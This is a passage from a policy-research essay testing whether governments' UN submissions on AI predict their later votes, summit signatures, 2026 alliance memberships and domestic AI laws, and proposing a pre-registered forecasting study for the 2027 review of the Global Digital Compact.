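Votes on other military uses of AI have been even more lopsided. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted the resolution that launched the 2025 consultation by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and of the two, only Russia replied to the consultation.

Russia also shows why attention to a subject is a bad predictor of support. In its 2025 statement to the First Committee, it said it "attaches great importance" to military applications of AI. An emphasis score would correctly rank it among the governments most engaged with the subject, but a forecaster who took engagement for support would have wrongly predicted a vote in favour.

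The American government did not reply to the UN's 2025 call, perhaps because the call went out three weeks after the new president took office and his administration had no agreed position in time. But the government had answered the previous two UN calls, so its silence is worth recording as a possible sign that its policy is changing.

### Two votes on civilian AI

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Ukraine abstained because one of the 40 was a Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Ukraine had sent a reply on military AI the year before, but even a careful analysis of it would not have predicted the abstention, which wasn't about AI.

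The November 2026 vote is the most useful so far because governments were so divided. Russia proposed a resolution on the governance of non-military AI, and the UN's Second Committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's *儘管西方反對，俄羅斯仍在聯合國推動通過一項人工智能決議* (2026) gives 42. By the UN's figures, 43 per cent of the states that voted or abstained voted yes, so predicting a yes from every state would have been wrong more often than right.

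Little in the draft looks controversial. It affirmed the UN's role in discussing AI for development and referred to the panel and the Dialogue, both of which the Assembly had created by consensus. According to Sputnik, it also said that AI should not be the exclusive privilege of a few countries or companies, and called for wider access for developing countries. Governments had put capacity-building first in their written submissions that spring. A forecaster relying on those submissions would probably have predicted an easy majority.

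EconoTimes reports that Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns about Russia's draft mainly procedural. Ireland, for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussion had begun. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no. Some of these explanations may politely cover an unwillingness to support anything Russia proposes, and the vote alone can't show whether they do. Either way, predicting the vote required knowing who sponsored the draft.

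Bloc membership didn't predict the vote very well either. Only 79 states voted yes, so at least 50 of the G77's more than 130 members did not, though some of them were absent. Zambia and China had launched a group of states promoting AI capacity-building in 2024, but Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. A close reading of what Zambia had asked for might have helped predict this, because a government that wants funds has grounds to withhold its vote from a text that doesn't provide them.

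Researchers can now properly check whether submissions predicted votes. The forms that governments sent in April 2026, seven months before the vote, are on the UN's website, and the committee's official record will list how each state voted. The Assembly is due to vote on the same text in December, which will provide a second measure of each government's position.

### Summit signatures

Britain and the United States were the two prominent governments that refused to sign the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, which about 60 countries signed. Both had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, and a British minister had spoken of extinction at the UN General Assembly. If signing any AI summit text counts as evidence of concern about risk, both governments seem to have stopped worrying.

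Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris statement on the same day, with nearly opposite justifications. The British government said that the statement did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. On that account, Britain stayed out because the statement contained too little about danger, as its earlier texts would lead one to expect. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A dataset that recorded only "did not sign" would treat the two refusals as the same. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, and how much that mattered can't be inferred from its earlier texts.

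The New Delhi summit a year later reversed the result. The host first reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, China and the United States. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about the benefits of AI, so a government could endorse it whether or not it feared catastrophe. An endorsement is therefore almost no evidence of concern about risk, and an earlier submission that forecast one would deserve little credit.

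Narrower texts are more revealing. NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) reports that the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, endorsed a joint declaration at the UN in September 2026 that called for greater oversight of advanced AI models. Ireland had sent no paper of its own on the Global Digital Compact and no reply on military AI, so a researcher would have had only the EU's text in those two rounds. Researchers may be most likely to misjudge governments like Ireland's, which rarely write alone but will sign something specific when a leader takes an interest.

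Binding treaties would be even better evidence, but governments don't have an equal chance to join them. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, adopted an AI convention in 2024. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate it were five Latin American countries and six rich OECD members. No African state took part, so the absence of an African government's signature is weak evidence of its views.

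### The alliances of 2026

Two rival groups of countries formed within a month of each other. In late June, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement in Washington supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and which will probably be based in Shanghai. Both figures come from Tanner and colleagues.

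The base-rate problem is reversed here, because only 15 per cent of UN members signed the Chinese agreement. A forecast that nobody would sign is therefore right for 85 per cent of them. The same forecast is right for 82 per cent in the case of the American statement. To do better, a method based on submissions would have to identify the signatories without wrongly naming too many other countries.

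Governments' earlier texts might help predict which of them become founders of a Chinese-led organisation. A government that borrows wording from China's resolution on capacity-building, or repeats its phrases about digital sovereignty, seems more likely to be a founder. However, trade with China, past votes alongside it and membership of the capacity-building group that China and Zambia started would probably predict the same governments, so the texts would be useful only if they improved on those predictions.

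Membership of the American side suggests that submissions on weapons, at least, didn't predict alliances. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths, gained ten new partners at its June meeting, five of them Latin American, according to Tanner and colleagues. Three of those five, Argentina, Chile and Costa Rica, had supported a treaty on autonomous weapons in their 2024 replies, while the United States opposed one. A government can consistently want both a weapons treaty and a place in the chip supply chain, but a single score for "closeness to the American view of AI" would have misplaced all three.

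If countries had signed the two groupings' texts independently and at random, about five would be on both lists (29 × 35 / 193 = 5.3), and the chance of no overlap would be about 1 in 500. Finding no country on both lists would therefore show that governments were choosing between the groupings. An overlap of five or more would suggest that many governments sign whatever offers them something, in which case membership would be weak evidence of their view of AI risk.

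### Domestic law

A law costs more than a submission, so it might show which governments mean what they write. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, in 19 countries and the EU as of 30 July 2026. None of the 20 has a company that trains models at the frontier. The researchers looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessing large-scale risks before release
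- evaluating and verifying models
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies and similar documents, which are closer to submissions than to legislation. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated, so a forecaster who predicted no such requirement in any of the other 19 would have been right without reading their submissions.

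Nearly four times as many of the prohibitions concerned what people do with an AI system as what the system can do. Bans on capabilities matter more for catastrophic risk, because a ban on misuse may come too late once a model can help design a pathogen. But the small number of capability bans doesn't prove that these governments are unconcerned. They can't license or tax companies in California or Beijing, so a very worried government might reasonably pursue an international agreement and pass no law at home.

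Nigeria's case shows that predictions of a country's AI laws can depend on which text a researcher uses. Its vice-president spoke of "paranoia" at the General Assembly in 2026, but its national strategy puts a high emphasis on safety, by Iluobe and Selvan's rating. Schwab and colleagues report that Nigeria and Kenya are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in their sample. The strategy was the better guide to Nigeria's draft obligations, perhaps because the officials who write strategies also write bills. A UN submission is probably a better guide than a speech but a worse one than a strategy, depending on which ministry drafted it.

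Brazil and Chile, which are legislating on AI ahead of several G7 members, both supported a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2024. Their submissions may have reflected a real wish to regulate AI or just a general preference for legal solutions, but two countries are too few to tell which.

A larger comparison would need a carefully chosen outcome. Schwab and colleagues find that 11 of the 20 jurisdictions have at least one provision in every area, and this nearly even split makes it a fair outcome to forecast. Predicting "yes" for all 20 would be right 11 times, so a method based on submissions would need to get about 16 right for luck to be an unlikely explanation of the improvement. Only provisions that a government adopted after it wrote its submission should count.

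### A test to register in advance

The Global Dialogue can't directly test whether submissions predict governments' later actions because, as the UN notes, it is not a negotiating forum, but the review of the Global Digital Compact could. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must also hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These consultations feed into the review in September 2027, when the General Assembly's 82nd session begins, so researchers would need to publish their forecasts before then.

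The study would use the forms that governments sent in April 2026 and those they send before the Dialogue of May 2027. Two people would code every sentence on catastrophic risk and on development by hand, without seeing the government's name, and would publish the scores before the review opens. The study would exclude governments that sent nothing from the comparison and report how many there were.

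The main outcome should be recorded votes on AI between September and December 2027, on both whole resolutions and separate paragraphs. The co-chairs' common understandings will presumably need consensus, so they won't show which governments differ. A vote should count only if at least 15 per cent of voting states don't vote yes. This threshold would have excluded the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons and included the 2026 vote on the Russian draft. Before each vote, people who haven't read the submissions should classify the text as tightening control of dangerous AI, widening access, or neither.

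There should be enough recorded votes. EconoTimes reports that the Second Committee approved 13 texts on the day of the Russian draft, 12 of them by recorded vote. If no AI text meets the 15 per cent rule, the fallback could be whether a government has joined, by the end of 2027, any open declaration that contains a specific measure against mass-casualty misuse or loss of control. Researchers must register this fallback now, before they see any results.

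The baseline forecast would use each government's bloc, income group and votes on AI in 2025 and 2026, along with the sponsor of the draft. The second would add the scores from the submissions. Researchers can tune both on the votes of late 2026, then freeze them. Each forecast gets a Brier score, which is its average squared error.

The number of governments limits what the test can detect. Suppose 60 governments have sent texts, a forecast that ignores the texts has an error of 0.16, and the improvement from including them varies between governments with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the average improvement is 0.08/√60, or about 0.01. An average improvement of 0.01 would therefore be indistinguishable from chance, while one of 0.02, an eighth of the original error, would be barely detectable. The real uncertainty is larger because members of a bloc vote together, and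 the test would be better if it covered several votes.

If adding the emphasis scores didn't improve the forecast, or made it worse, the result would rule out a gain larger than about 0.02, and researchers should stop using the scores to predict votes. The condition for catastrophic risk is stricter. Within the same bloc, governments that wrote about catastrophe should support paragraphs on dangerous AI more often than governments that didn't. If they don't, the risk scores have failed, even if the development scores succeed.

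A vote unrelated to AI would serve as a control. On the day it considered the Russian draft, the committee also approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. If scores from AI submissions predict a similar trade vote in 2027 as well as they predict the AI votes, they are measuring a government's general political alignment, not its view of AI.

The registration should also include a rule for countries whose government changes between the submission and the vote. The simplest rule is to keep these countries in the main result, since anyone using submissions to predict votes would face the same problem, and to publish a second result without them. The difference would show how much of the error comes from elections and coups, which no reading of a submission could correct.
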